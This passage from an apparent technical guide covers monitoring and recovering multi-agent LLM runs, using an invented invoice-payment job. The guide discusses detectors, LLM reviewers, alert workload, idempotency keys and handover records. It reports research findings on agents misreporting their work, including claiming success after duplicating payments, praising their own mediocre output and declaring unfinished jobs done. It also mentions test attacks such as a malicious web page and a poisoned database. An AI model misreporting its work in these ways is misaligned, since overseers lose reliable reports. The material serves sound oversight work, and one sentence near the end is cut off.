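These figures probably overstate how well the detectors would work in real use. About 62% of the stock-market traces and 64% of the research traces were anomalous, so a program that flagged everything would have scored that much. The label for repeated calls can also nearly be derived from two features the detectors received, the total number of steps and the number of different steps. That label would mark even a faultless night of the payment job as anomalous, because the coordinator has to call the reader once per invoice.

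The best detector missed 13 of 438 anomalies in the stock-market test, and the detector trained only on normal traces missed the same 13. Most were short runs that took a wrong path without a loop or an error. These are the cases where an operator most needs help. The paper lists 4,275 traces in the stock-market dataset, but its two classes add up to 4,725.

*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) adds the agents' language to the comparison. Its detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. The detector learns from normal runs of one application, so it rebuilds those well, and a large error on a new run suggests something unusual happened. One version uses operational measures such as duration and token use, another uses a numerical representation of the text, and a third combines the two.

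The researchers simulated over 2,000 normal runs of each application and tested the detectors on sets of 200 runs, half of them failures. Averaged over seven kinds of test, the combined version had an accuracy of 75%, caught 77% of the failures and flagged 27% of the normal runs. Its accuracy was highest, at 94%, when a malicious web page led an agent to follow one link after another, which makes a run visibly longer. When the researchers poisoned the database that the agents consulted, its accuracy fell to 48%, slightly worse than chance, while the text-only version's was 72%.

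Most of these failures were deliberate attacks, and two of the applications were built only to provoke invented facts or biased answers. An accidental error, such as misreading an invoice, may produce a much weaker signal. The researchers also used known failures to set the alarm threshold, and a new deployment won't have these. An operator has to retrain the detector after some changes, such as replacing a tool, but the training takes only minutes.

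A detector can also use the model's internal numerical states. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* compares such a detector with simpler ones on 660 customer-service runs. It reports the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen failed run higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is chance. A detector using only transcript length reached 0.64. The one using internal states reached 0.79, but only 0.62 on failures without a tool error. Many operators couldn't use this method because providers of hosted models seldom give access to those states.

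### Asking a second model to judge the work

An operator can ask a second language model to judge the meaning of an agent's results while the run continues. For example, the second model can judge whether €1.20 is the right reading of "€1.200,00", which counting calls can't establish. When a result is wrong, the trace often already contains evidence against it that the second model could find.

*ASCon* (2026) includes a prompt for checking a run while it is in progress. The reviewing model receives the user's task and everything the agents have done so far, and looks for an action or result that conflicts with the task, its constraints or earlier valid information. The prompt includes an instruction not to report a failure merely because the task is unfinished or an agent is still exploring. Without it, the model could raise a false alarm at the first check, when every run is unfinished.

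Automated review is attractive because no team can read a thousand traces a day. A reviewing model can also recognise problems that leave operational measures unchanged. In tests by Solomon and colleagues, a GPT-4o reviewer was more accurate than any of their own detectors at identifying biased answers (91% against at most 66%) and the poisoned database (80% against at most 72%).

But the same reviewer flagged 87% of the normal runs in the test with the malicious web page. In *Structural Baselines Matter*, a Mistral model used as the reviewer called 99% of runs failures, and even its estimated probabilities separated good runs from bad ones no better than chance. Success in that test depended on the final state of a database, and a correct run could end with the same polite handover to a human as a failed one. Newer models may review better, but they would still need access to the outcome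 as well as the conversation.

Another objection is that language-model reviewers are slow and expensive. The fastest one in the LumiMAS tests took an average of 8.4 seconds per decision, while the autoencoder took 0.06. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) points out that judging a run after every turn requires repeated calls to an expensive model. It also finds that only a few turns help much in predicting whether a run will fail, and that they tend to come late. Early checks therefore cost money and often reveal little, but an operator who waits for better evidence has less time to act.

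Running a light check first can reduce the computation that monitoring requires. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's classifiers, which look for policy violations in a model's output. The extra computation fell from 23% to about 1% when Anthropic ran a light check on all traffic and kept the heavier analysis for the small share that looked risky.

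The weakness of this arrangement is that the second model never reviews a failure that the first check misses. Invoice 7 involved no loop, error or unusual delay, so it would probably pass the first check. Srikumar and Nguyen advise companies to monitor more heavily where the stakes are higher. For the payment job, that could mean sending the second model every payment outside a supplier's usual range, regardless of the first check's result.

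They also answer critics who would rather restrict agents than monitor them. They argue that restrictions help, but only against failures that somebody predicted. For run 41, an operator would want both a fixed rule that blocks unusual amounts and some monitoring for mistakes that nobody thought to block.

### How many alerts will people have to read?

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agent jobs a day and 2% of them fail. Its detector catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 5% of the good runs. It therefore flags 18 of the 20 failures and 49 of the 980 good runs. Reviewers receive 67 alerts a day, of which about 27% are real failures. Checking them all at five minutes each takes about 5.6 hours.

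The share of real alerts depends on the failure rate *p*, the share of failures caught *c* and the false-alarm rate *f*:

share of alerts that are real = *p* × *c* / (*p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

The table varies the example. Its last row uses the average detection and false-alarm rates of LumiMAS's combined detector.

| 1,000 runs a day | Real alerts | False alerts | Share real | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
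| 2% fail | 18 | 49 | 27% | 5.6 hours |
| 0.5% fail | 4.5 | 50 | 8% | 4.5 hours |
| 0.1% fail | 0.9 | 50 | 2% | 4.2 hours |
| 2% fail, false alarms cut to 1% | 18 | 10 | 65% | 2.3 hours |
| 2% fail, LumiMAS's average rates | 15 | 262 | 6% | 23 hours |

As failures become rarer, the work of reviewing alerts hardly shrinks, because nearly all of it comes from false alarms on good runs. After a team reduces its failures from 2% to 0.1%, reviewing alerts still takes over four hours a day and turns up about one real problem. Reviewers who see about 55 false alarms for every real one may well stop reading carefully. Srikumar and Nguyen warn of this, citing computer security, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day and 71% of the staff in monitoring centres report burnout.

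The detector based on internal states has the same problem. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, 25% of its alerts are real when 5% of runs fail, but only 6% are real when 1% fail. *Structural Baselines Matter* therefore recommends using the scores to rank runs for human review. A team with two hours a day could read the 24 most suspicious runs and would at least know how much work to expect.

Each check during a run adds another chance of a false alarm. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, a good run with 50 checks has a 39% chance of at least one. Real checks on the same run aren't independent, so the true figure could be lower, but even a low rate per check can still produce more false alarms than reviewers can handle.

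Small differences between agent systems can also change reviewers' workload considerably. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review for 39.2% of its cases and the other for 29.6%. At 1,000 runs a day and five minutes per review, the difference would be eight hours of work a day.

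These figures exclude the two failures a day that the detector misses. Reviewers will find those only if they also read some runs that triggered no alert. In Wu's system, people found about 70% of the silent failures by reading the ordinary output.

### When should an alert interrupt the run?

Agents often correct their own mistakes, so an alert at every error would interrupt many runs that were about to recover. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 traces of agents using websites and desktop programs and found 1,403 errors. The agents recovered from 725 of these (52%) without help, often within a few steps. In one trace, an agent looking for a flight typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed the mistake a step later and reopened the airline's site.

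The share was much lower in the web tasks (66 of 201 errors) than in the desktop tasks (659 of 1,202). The two groups used different models and agent software. The web traces also lacked the original screenshots, so some recoveries may not be visible in them.

Duan and colleagues built a tool that uses up to five of an agent's recent steps to predict whether the agent will recover. It scored 9% higher, in relative terms, than the best existing method on a standard classification measure. They did not test whether interrupting runs based on these predictions would help agents finish more tasks.

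Their definition of recovery covers the error but not all of its consequences. An agent that types in the wrong box and then corrects it has done no harm. A payment agent that sends €1.20, notices the mistake and sends the remaining €1,198.80 has also recovered in a sense, but the supplier now has two payments to reconcile. It makes sense to give an agent a few steps to correct a reversible action, but to hold an irreversible one as soon as a check flags a possible problem.

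Holding a payment also means that nobody has to respond within seconds. The reviewer in the first example has up to 5.6 hours of alerts to work through, and a supplier can usually wait that long for a payment. Meanwhile, the harness can continue with the other invoices.

### What a useful alert contains

An alert should let its reader decide without first having to investigate the whole run, which Wu's bare "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" did not. For invoice 7, a harness that compares amounts with the original purchase orders could send something like this:

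```
PAYMENT HELD (invented)   run 41, invoice 7, 02:08:20

Effect      The supplier would be underpaid by €1,198.80
Suspected   Reader agent, model call at 02:07:24
Evidence    Invoice: "€1.200,00"   Reader: "1.20"
            Purchase order: €1,200.00
At risk     Invoice 7 unpaid; invoices 8 to 20 may use
            the same notation
Owner       Finance operations, duty officer
Actions     [Pay €1,200.00]  [Read the invoice again]
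            [Skip and continue]  [Stop the run]
```

The effect comes first so that the duty officer can judge how urgent the matter is. The alert labels the step "suspected" because methods for locating faults are often wrong. It shows the original text beside the agent's reading so that a person can check the suspicion quickly. The line on state at risk shows what has already happened and what could happen next. Naming an owner makes it less likely that everyone on a mailing list leaves the alert to someone else.

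The actions a warning offers matter as much as its diagnosis. If the officer could only stop the run, a false alarm would leave 14 suppliers unpaid, and the officer might learn to dismiss such alerts. "Skip and continue" limits the harm if either the detector or the officer makes a mistake.

The warning about the second fault in run 41 would have to come from a different sender, the part of the harness outside the container, because any alerting software inside stopped when the platform killed the container at 02:14. The operator should also keep the alerts in the permanent record. *Structural Baselines Matter* points out that somebody could use a detector that takes little compute to find failing runs and drop them without reporting it, and a complete list of alerts would expose this.

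### Do better interfaces help people find faults?

A person who opens an alert may still have to read the trace. In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave people two failed runs with 71 and 90 messages (roughly 6,400 and 7,200 words). Participants spent about ten of their 15 minutes reading before trying a first change.

They were using AGDebugger, which saves the agents' state before every message. A developer can return to an earlier message, edit it and let the agents continue from there. In the main part of the study, eight other people received a list of the known errors and had 30 minutes to steer a run to the right answer. They made 24 edits, and 14 of these gave an agent more specific instructions.

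*DiLLS* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool meant to reduce how much people have to read. It uses a language model to summarise a run in three layers. The top layer shows the plans and how far each one got, the middle layer shows the steps within an action, and the bottom layer contains the original log. Participants had 20 minutes to find faults in one run using DiLLS and 20 minutes to find faults in another using a plain chronological log.

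*AgentGUI* (2026) presents an interface for following long runs and tests how quickly people can answer questions about them, such as what the agent produced and how it spent its time. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked the harder question of whether people can tell if an agent's answer is correct. Their final design lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and links each one to the relevant place in the trace.

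| Study | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epperson and colleagues (AGDebugger) | 6, then 8 others | 5 of the 6 preferred it to a version without resets; 2 of the 8 reached the right answer |
| Sheng and colleagues (DiLLS) | 12 | 3.67 faults reported per person, against 2.25 with the plain log; confidence 4.50 against 3.42 out of 5 |
| *AgentGUI* | 8 | 90 seconds per question against 145; 93% correct against 80% |
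| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (requirements and assumptions) | 12 | 77% correct against 73%; 221 seconds per answer against 233 |

Better presentation clearly helps people find their way around a trace, but the evidence that it improves their judgement is much weaker. With DiLLS, all three people who examined a case agreed on 58% of the faults, compared with 20% for the plain log. They may have agreed because they found the real faults, or because they had read the same machine-written summaries. The researchers counted the faults people reported but did not check them against an independent list.

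The two successes with AGDebugger may be partly luck, since rerunning an agent can change the result even without an edit. Participants often couldn't tell whether an edit had made a difference. The tool also can't undo outside actions, such as sending an email.

In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants who wrongly accepted an incorrect answer were more confident with the new design than with the old one, averaging 4.82 out of 7 compared with 3.64. The new design based the ticks beside each requirement on the agent's own reasoning, so a false claim by the agent also received a green tick. Many participants justified a wrong verdict by saying the agent's process looked reasonable. With only 12 participants, the size of the effect is uncertain, but an interface that repeats an agent's claims in a tidier form can plausibly make them more convincing.

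People still do much of this checking. In a survey of 86 deployed systems cited by Wang, Wen and colleagues, 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. They also cite an experiment in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing silent defects, because their general checks could not have exposed them. In run 41, confirming that the payment service is working would be a general check. The useful check is to open the invoice and compare the two amounts, so the alert should show them side by side.

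## What does a run leave behind when it ends or is killed?

If no warning arrives in time to stop a bad payment, or the platform kills the run first, the operator has to work out what the run has already changed before anyone restarts it. A normal ending also leaves state behind, but a kill is harder to handle because the agents can't complete their records or release the resources they were holding.

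### Six classes of residual state

The table groups the things a run can leave behind by where the operator can find them and whether anyone can undo them. A lock is a marker that keeps two programs from changing the same data at once, and a credential is a password, token or approval that lets an agent act.

| Class | How an operator can list it | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Saved conversation and memory | Search the checkpoint and memory stores for the run's number | Usually, by restoring an earlier version, though summaries made from it may remain |
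| Work in progress | Compare the task list with the finished results | The operator can resume or cancel it |
| Files and database rows | Compare snapshots from before and after the run, or read the change log | Usually, from a backup, unless others have since used or changed the data |
| External effects, such as payments and emails | Ask the outside service | Seldom, though a second action may offset the first |
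| Running resources, such as rented machines | Read the provider's list of what it is billing for | The operator can stop them but not recover the money spent |
| Locks and credentials | Read the lock table and the list of issued tokens | The operator can release locks and revoke credentials |

Listing what a run leaves behind is much easier if the harness labels everything the agents create with the run's number. The list also has to cover the whole system. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (Feng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes one agent's local state from the system's state, which includes task progress, shared results and the status of resources. In the invented run 41, the coordinator rented the sandbox, so an operator who examined only the payment agent's state would miss the sandbox.

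Another risk of restoring an agent is that it can bring back a credential the agent has already used. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an employee whose agent gets a manager's single-use approval and deletes one customer's data. The employee then rewinds the agent to before the deletion and tells it to delete another customer's data. In both simulated attempts, the approval service accepted the approval again because it checked only the signature. When the service kept its own list of used approvals, it rejected the reused approvals.

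### Checkpoints and resumption

A checkpoint is a saved copy of an agent system's internal state, such as the messages so far, the results of finished steps and the next step. To resume a run, the harness loads the latest checkpoint and continues from there. Suppose the harness in run 41 saves a checkpoint after each invoice, in a database outside the container. The last checkpoint was saved at 02:13:09 and covers 11 invoices. A resumed run would start at invoice 12, with no record of the payment the original run had already begun.

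A checkpoint also preserves mistakes. This one contains the wrong amount for invoice 7, €1.20. Restoring the agents' own state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues examined.

Frameworks also differ in how they handle finished work when a run resumes. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) compares their documented behavior with their actual behavior.

| Framework | Documentation | Khan's tests |
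|---|---|---|
| CrewAI 1.15.2 | Finished work does not run again | Finished steps with outside effects ran again |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 | Code before a wait may run again, so developers must make it safe to repeat | As documented |
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | The framework reuses the stored results of finished tasks | It did so after a planned pause, but ran recorded work again after a kill |

These tests used no language model, so the frameworks themselves caused the repeats. Khan also had several processes resume one run that was waiting for a single human approval. In 36 of 40 test configurations, every process carried out the approved action. Later versions of the frameworks may behave differently, and Khan has not yet released the test code. Operators can check their own system by killing a harmless test run between two recorded steps and seeing which steps run again.

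### Why payment 12 is in doubt

When the platform killed run 41, the payment agent was paying invoice 12, for €640. The harness normally goes through five steps.

1. The payment agent asks for a transfer, and the harness opens a span at 02:13:58.
2. The harness sends the request to the payment service.
3. The payment service moves the money and sends a confirmation.
4. The harness records the payment in the company's database.
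5. The harness saves a new checkpoint.

The kill came between steps 1 and 4. If the request had not left yet, no money moved. If the request was on its way, the money had not moved at 02:14 but would move later. If the payment service had already acted, the supplier has the money and only the record is missing. The run's records look the same in all three cases.

Recording the payment before sending it creates a different problem. If the run is killed between the two steps, the database lists invoice 12 as paid although the supplier has received nothing. A careless restart may then never pay the invoice, whereas sending the payment first could make it pay twice. A single database can avoid both problems with a transaction, which makes two changes together or not at all. But the company's database and the payment service are separate systems, and no transaction covers both.

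### The full inventory of run 41

An operator who checks all six classes the next morning would find the following.

| What run 41 left (invented) | Where the operator finds it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A checkpoint covering invoices 1 to 11 | The checkpoint database | It contains the wrong amount for invoice 7 |
| Invoice 12 begun, invoices 13 to 20 untouched | The coordinator's task list, beside the payment records | Nine invoices have no recorded payment |
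| 11 rows marked "paid" | The company's database | The row for invoice 7 hides a debt |
| Copies of 12 invoices | The killed container's disk | They disappear if the platform replaces the container, but the originals remain |
| 11 completed payments | The payment service's books | The supplier of invoice 7 is owed €1,198.80 |
| A possible payment of €640 for invoice 12 | The payment service's books, perhaps after a delay | Nobody knows yet whether the money moved |
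| A running sandbox, rented at 02:00:10 | The provider's list of rented machines | It is still costing money |
| A lock on the list of unpaid invoices | The lock table | The next run cannot start until somebody releases it |
| An access token for the payment service | The service's list of issued tokens | It works until it expires or somebody revokes it |

It is safer for the operator to stop the sandbox and revoke the token at once, then settle invoices 7 and 12, and release the lock last. Releasing the lock first would let the next scheduled run start and pay invoice 12 while that invoice's status is still unknown.

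### Recording the intention and asking the service

A harness can make a payment in doubt much easier to find by recording each payment request before sending it. It writes the invoice, payee, amount and request identifier to a store outside the container, and sends the request only after the store confirms the entry. After a kill, any entry without a recorded outcome needs checking. The start record in run 41's trace can also point to a payment in doubt, but a kill can destroy trace records, so they shouldn't be the only copy.

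The recorded intention doesn't show whether the payment went through, so somebody still has to check with the payment service. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how well agents do this in 25,930 trials with nine recent models and six simulated services. The agents kept running, but the reply to one of their requests was lost or misleading. When the service had acted and only its reply was lost, six frontier models repeated the action in 0.5% of trials, because they usually checked first. They repeated it in 56% of trials when the original request was still on its way. Agents reported success in 90% of all trials in which they caused a duplicate.

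Li proves that checking cannot always prevent duplicates. Suppose a recovery rule guarantees that an invoice is paid within time *T* of the missing reply. If the first request never arrived, the rule must send a second one before *T*. Now suppose the first request is only slow and takes effect after *T*. Until then, every check gives the same answer as if the request had never arrived, so the rule again sends a second one, and the supplier is paid twice.

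Checking works if the service guarantees a maximum delay Δ for processing a request. The harness can then wait for

Δ + λ

before it checks, where λ is the time a completed payment takes to appear in the service's records. But few services publish such a limit. In Li's tests with delays between 40 seconds and two hours, a harness that assumed a maximum of one hour got the right result in 84% of trials, at an average of 50 simulated minutes each.

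A check that can't detect a delayed payment may be worse than no check. After faults in which the action had taken effect or was about to, the frontier models duplicated 28 to 31% of the actions they could look up (excluding those protected against repeats), but only 13% of those they couldn't. When they couldn't look up an action, they usually asked a human operator, who in the simulation could find out what had happened. For invoice 12, an operator should ask the payment service about both pending and completed requests.

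### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key is an identifier that a caller attaches to a request so that the service can recognise a repeat. Li's simulated billing service follows the rules of the payment company Stripe. If a request reuses an earlier key with the same details, the service returns the original result and moves no more money. If it reuses the key with different details, the service rejects it.

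With a reliable key, the next run can send payment 12 again. If the first request arrived, the service returns its result, and if it didn't, the service pays now. If the first request arrives later, the service treats it as the repeat. When Li allowed keys on every action that could create a duplicate, agents attached one in 98% of trials, and the rate of duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 repeats that reused the original key while the first request was still on its way caused a duplicate. Duplicates occurred when agents sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the second, for example by adding "-retry1".

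A language model is therefore a poor source for the key. Zheng and colleagues describe an agent that sends $500 to Bob under a random reference it generated. The agent crashes after the payment, and the harness restores it to a checkpoint from before the payment. The agent then generates a new reference, so the bank pays Bob again. In tests with a simulated bank, the duplicate payment occurred in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one.

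Computing the key from the text of the request doesn't help if a model generates that text again, because any change in wording gives a different key. Even at temperature zero, small rounding differences in the processors can change the wording.

```
KEYS FOR THE €640 INVOICE (invented)

Computed from the payment message
  Run 41   "Invoice 2026-0417, office chairs"     -> 7f3a...
  Run 42   "Payment for chairs, inv. 2026-0417"   -> c91e...
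  Result   two keys, so the service may pay twice

Built from the company's invoice records
  Run 41   supplier-318/2026-0417/payment
  Run 42   supplier-318/2026-0417/payment
  Result   one key, so the service recognises the repeat
```

The second key stays the same in both runs because the invoice number existed before either run, and the harness copies it from the company's records without involving a model. The key includes the supplier because two suppliers may use the same invoice number. It must not include the run's number or the invoice's place in that night's list, because both would change in run 42. The payment for the shortfall on invoice 7 needs its own key, such as one ending in "correction-1". If the next run reused the first payment's key with a different amount, a service with Stripe's rules would reject the request. Operators should also check how long the service stores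 its keys.

A key that the harness computes from a request's content has another weakness, because two identical requests may both be intended. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, examined recorded runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. In each case, a block of the agent's code failed after some of its actions had taken effect, but the agent itself did not crash. They estimate that about 25% of such failures led to a harmful recovery (95% interval roughly 16 to 34%). In their sample, two-thirds of the harmful recoveries repeated an action. The rest deleted a user's data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product.

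Trofimov and Novikov then calculated that a key computed from each request's content would have matched every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries. But in 30 cases, 23 of them harmless, it would also have matched actions that the task required. For example, an agent that had emptied its shopping cart needed to add the same product again. Nearly all the confirmed cases came from the shopping app, where people may well want the same thing twice. A company pays each invoice once, so the invoice number separates a repeat from a new payment much more reliably.

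### Compensating actions

If a wrong action has already taken effect, the operator can sometimes compensate with a new action, such as a refund or a cancellation. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep state over long periods, describes SagaLLM, which applies this idea to work shared by several agents. SagaLLM gives steps a compensating action in advance, for use when a later step fails.

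Compensation, such as a refund, leaves the original action in the record. Li counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate because the service still charged the customer twice. Compensation also depends on knowing which actions took effect, since asking for a refund makes no sense if the money never left. An agent that cleans up without this knowledge can do further damage. In three of the cases that Trofimov and Novikov examined, the recovery emptied a shopping cart that had existed before the run.

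The simplest compensation for invoice 7 is to send the missing €1,198.80, because recalling the €1.20 first would only give the supplier another entry to reconcile.

### What 433 deployed systems do after a kill

A run can be recovered only if its saved state survives the kill, and in many deployed systems the state is lost. In *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget*, Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak (2026) studied 433 public projects that run LangGraph agents in containers. LangGraph's documentation describes agents that keep conversations, wait indefinitely for a person's approval and resume interrupted work. But container platforms treat containers as disposable and may stop or replace them during normal operation. Docker, for example, by default gives a program 10 seconds to stop before killing it, whereas LangGraph's production server allows up to 180 seconds for running work to finish.

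The researchers derived 14 "operational contracts" from such conflicts. These are guarantees that a deployment must provide for its agents to work properly through restarts, kills and updates. A language model paired statements from the two sets of documentation, and two researchers checked and merged the results. They could judge 10 of the contracts from the projects' code and deployment files, but the other four need a test on a running system.

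| What the deployment must ensure | Projects that break it, of those judged |
|---|---|
| Saved state survives a restart | 99 of 265 (37.4%) |
| Saved state survives replacement of the container | 110 of 265 (41.5%) |
| All copies of the system reach the same state | 3 of 19 |
| The database is ready before setup begins | 6 of 42 |
| Running work has time to finish before a forced stop | 8 of 8 |
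| The request to stop reaches the application | 3 of 15 |
| The system saves progress during a run | 1 of 9 |
| The server restarts after a crash | 6 of 7 |
| An update leaves a worker running | 7 of 8 |
| Releasing paid resources doesn't depend only on shutdown code | 14 of 22 |
| Repeating a step doesn't repeat harmful side effects | Needs a running test (applies to 87) |
| Interrupted runs resume | Needs a running test (applies to 61) |
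| The memory limit is large enough for all simultaneous runs | Needs a running test (applies to 53) |
| Users can reconnect to a partly delivered answer | Needs a running test (applies to 155) |

Of the 99 projects that lost their state on a restart, 77 had no lasting storage. The other 22 had some but did not save the agents' state to it. A restart would also lose the paused run in 23 of 56 projects that pause for human input.

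Of 61 projects that run agents in the background, 54 have no way to resume an interrupted run, although 28 of those 54 save its state. Of the 22 projects that rent sandboxes or other paid resources, 14 either never release them or release them only through shutdown code, which doesn't execute if the run is killed.

The researchers marked a contract as broken only when they found evidence of a failure, so they may have missed some. But the sample consists of public GitHub projects with at least 10 stars, and companies that depend on their agents may take more care.

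To test their predictions, the researchers ran 12 of the projects and stopped, restarted, replaced or killed their containers, repeating each event three times. For saved conversations, for example, they restarted the container, asked a question that depended on earlier messages, and checked whether those messages still reached the model. The predicted failure occurred in 14 of 16 cases. Both exceptions came from one project, whose ready-made container image included safeguards that its public code didn't show. Of the eight tests predicted to pass, seven did and one was inconclusive. The researchers chose the 12 projects to cover many contracts, so the results support their reading of the code but don't show how common the failures are.

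The project IdeaGo saved its finished steps, but its interrupted run stayed marked "in progress" and never continued. LambChat, another project, resumed within 30 seconds. Two projects on LangGraph's production server also resumed, after 10 to 221 seconds, but repeated the interrupted step's call to the model. If such a step includes a payment without a reliable key to prevent duplicates, resuming it could pay the supplier twice.

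Mastouri and colleagues also searched 39,261 code changes and discussions on GitHub and found 122 fixes for failures caused by such events. In 12 fixes, developers moved the agents' state from temporary memory to persistent storage. In six, they made the system check for abandoned resources at start-up and release them, and in five they used a key or similar marker to prevent external actions from being repeated.

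Only 80 of the 122 repairs (66%) fully provided the missing guarantee. Of 13 repairs meant to let running work finish, 11 left the 10-second limit unchanged. Of 23 repairs for interrupted runs, eight reported the interruption instead of resuming the work. The researchers count these as partial, but for a payment job like run 41, reporting to a person may be the better choice until somebody has resolved the payment in doubt.

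### Why restoring the memory doesn't restore the rest

An operator may want to return to a known good state instead of repairing each item. Ding and colleagues distinguish three operations that people call rollback: restoring an agent's internal state, such as a stored fact; compensating for a partly finished workflow; and undoing an effect outside the system. Of the 435 works they classified, 269 deal with retrieving stored state, but only 27 include any rollback mechanism, and few of those can undo an outside effect. They describe their collection as a map of the field, not a full census, so the figures don't measure what commercial products can do.

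The part of a system that can roll back state is usually separate from the part that stores an agent's memory. Some memory systems borrow checkpoints from operating systems, but Ding and colleagues find that these systems don't link a checkpoint to the decisions that relied on it. *ChronoMem* (2026) presents a tool that returns an agent's whole long-term memory to an earlier version, but the tool doesn't restore databases or the agent's environment. Restoring a database from backup recovers its rows but leaves the agent's memory unchanged.

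In run 41, restoring the agents' memory to 02:00 would erase their record of 11 real payments. Restoring the company's database to midnight would erase the company's record of them too, but the suppliers would still have the money. To trace outside actions back to memory, the harness would have to record which stored information each action relied on. If the €1.20 had come from a saved note that a point always marks decimals, the operator could then find every other payment that relied on that note.

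## How does the next run learn what went wrong in the last one?

A mistake during a run doesn't change the language model, and the text the model worked from is gone after the run unless the harness saves it and loads it again. If the invented run 42 starts with the same instructions as run 41, its reader agent is as likely as before to read "€1.200,00" as €1.20. Resuming from the last checkpoint wouldn't help, because that checkpoint contains the wrong amount.

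An agent, the harness or the operator has to write down what happened in a handover record, and the harness has to load that record into the next run's context at the start. Agents can't add to the record once their run is killed, so the harness or the operator may have to write part of it.

### Four ways to carry knowledge over

| Method | What the harness stores | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
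| Prose progress note | A few paragraphs by the last agent | Can explain reasons and half-finished work | The agent may leave something out or get it wrong |
| Structured task list | One entry per task, with its status | Shows what remains to be done | Has little room for why a task failed |
| Event log with a computed summary | Every recorded problem, attempt and fix, in order | Keeps the history, and the same log always gives the same summary | Grows with time and lacks whatever nobody logged |
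| Search over past cases | Notes on earlier failures, filed by topic or error message | A large collection takes up no context until an agent needs it | The agent has to search, and needs something to search for |

Each method could fail on run 41. A progress note that reads "paid 11 invoices, continue with invoice 12" would omit the underpayment and could lead to a double payment. A task list would show invoice 7 as done. Searching past cases by error message would not find the misreading, which produced none. An event log would contain the misreading only if somebody had noticed and recorded it.

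### Anthropic's harness of November 2025

Developers of coding agents ran into this problem early, because building a large program takes more work than fits in one context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* compares the situation to a software project where engineers work in shifts and each arrives with no memory of the previous shift.

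In Anthropic's experiments, agents kept failing in two ways. An agent would try to build the whole application at once and run out of context partway, leaving the next agent to guess what had happened from a half-finished, undocumented feature. Later in a project, a new agent would see that much of the application existed and declare the job done.

Anthropic responded by giving the first session a job of its own. An initializer agent prepares four things for the sessions that follow:

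- a set-up script, init.sh
- a progress file, claude-progress.txt, where agents log what they have done
- a list of features, each with test steps and a field called "passes" that starts as false
- a first saved version of the files in Git, a tool that keeps their history

The list for a copy of the claude.ai website had more than 200 features. One entry covered the "New Chat" button and had five test steps, from opening the main interface to checking that the new conversation appears in the sidebar.

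A coding agent takes over in every later session and works in this order:

1. It reads the progress file and the Git history, then looks in the feature list for something that doesn't work yet.
2. It runs the set-up script and tests whether the existing application still works.
3. It builds one feature.
4. It tests the feature in a browser, as a user would.
5. It updates the feature list, saves the code in Git and adds to the progress file.

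The test in step 2 comes before any new work because new code can hide an existing failure, as the training provider JR Academy points out in its guide to such harnesses. The guide also recommends a feature list that agents can't rewrite, which would keep them from declaring success by dropping a requirement. For step 4, ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* mentions Puppeteer, a tool that lets software control a browser.

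The weak point is step 5. An agent that runs out of context or dies before then leaves no note about its last piece of work. Git can help the next session recover the code, but it has no record of outside actions such as payments. In Osmani, in *Long-running Agents*|

As a rough estimate, a working version can be built in an evening with a script and a JSON file, and most of the remaining work goes into making it recoverable, secure and observable.

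### What the 2026 design changed

In 2026, Anthropic rebuilt the harness around three agents. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification, but leaves out technical details because a mistake in them would carry over into everything built on them. A generator writes the code, at first one feature at a time. An evaluator clicks through the running application and grades it. If the application scores below the threshold on any criterion, the work goes back to the generator.

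Anthropic separated the evaluator from the generator because agents tended to praise their own work even when it was plainly mediocre. Before each piece of work, the two agents agreed in writing on the criteria for finishing it, such as 27 criteria for a game's level editor. At first the evaluator was also too lenient, finding real faults but then deciding they didn't matter and approving the work. An engineer had to read its logs and revise its instructions several times.

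The new design also stopped clearing the context between sessions. The older harness cleared it because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up work early when it seemed to be nearing its context limit. Compaction, which summarises the conversation so that the same agent can continue, had not fixed the problem. This behaviour largely disappeared with Claude Opus 4.5, so one continuous session with compaction was enough. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* concludes more generally that harnesses contain assumptions about a model's weaknesses, and that these assumptions go out of date.

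In a test with a one-sentence request for a video game maker, the three-agent harness produced a playable game, while a single agent produced one that didn't respond to input. The harness cost over 20 times as much. This was one comparison, judged by the engineer who built the harness, so it is weak evidence of how large the benefit usually is.

Longer sessions reduce the number of planned handovers, but not unplanned ones. The platform would have killed run 41 at 02:14 whichever model the run used.

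### A log with a computed summary

Agents that overwrite their notes can lose the history of a failure. *PROJECTMEM* (Malo and Qiu, 2026) avoids this with an append-only log. Each entry is an issue, an attempt to solve it, a fix, a decision or a general note. Each attempt has an outcome of "worked", "failed" or "partial".

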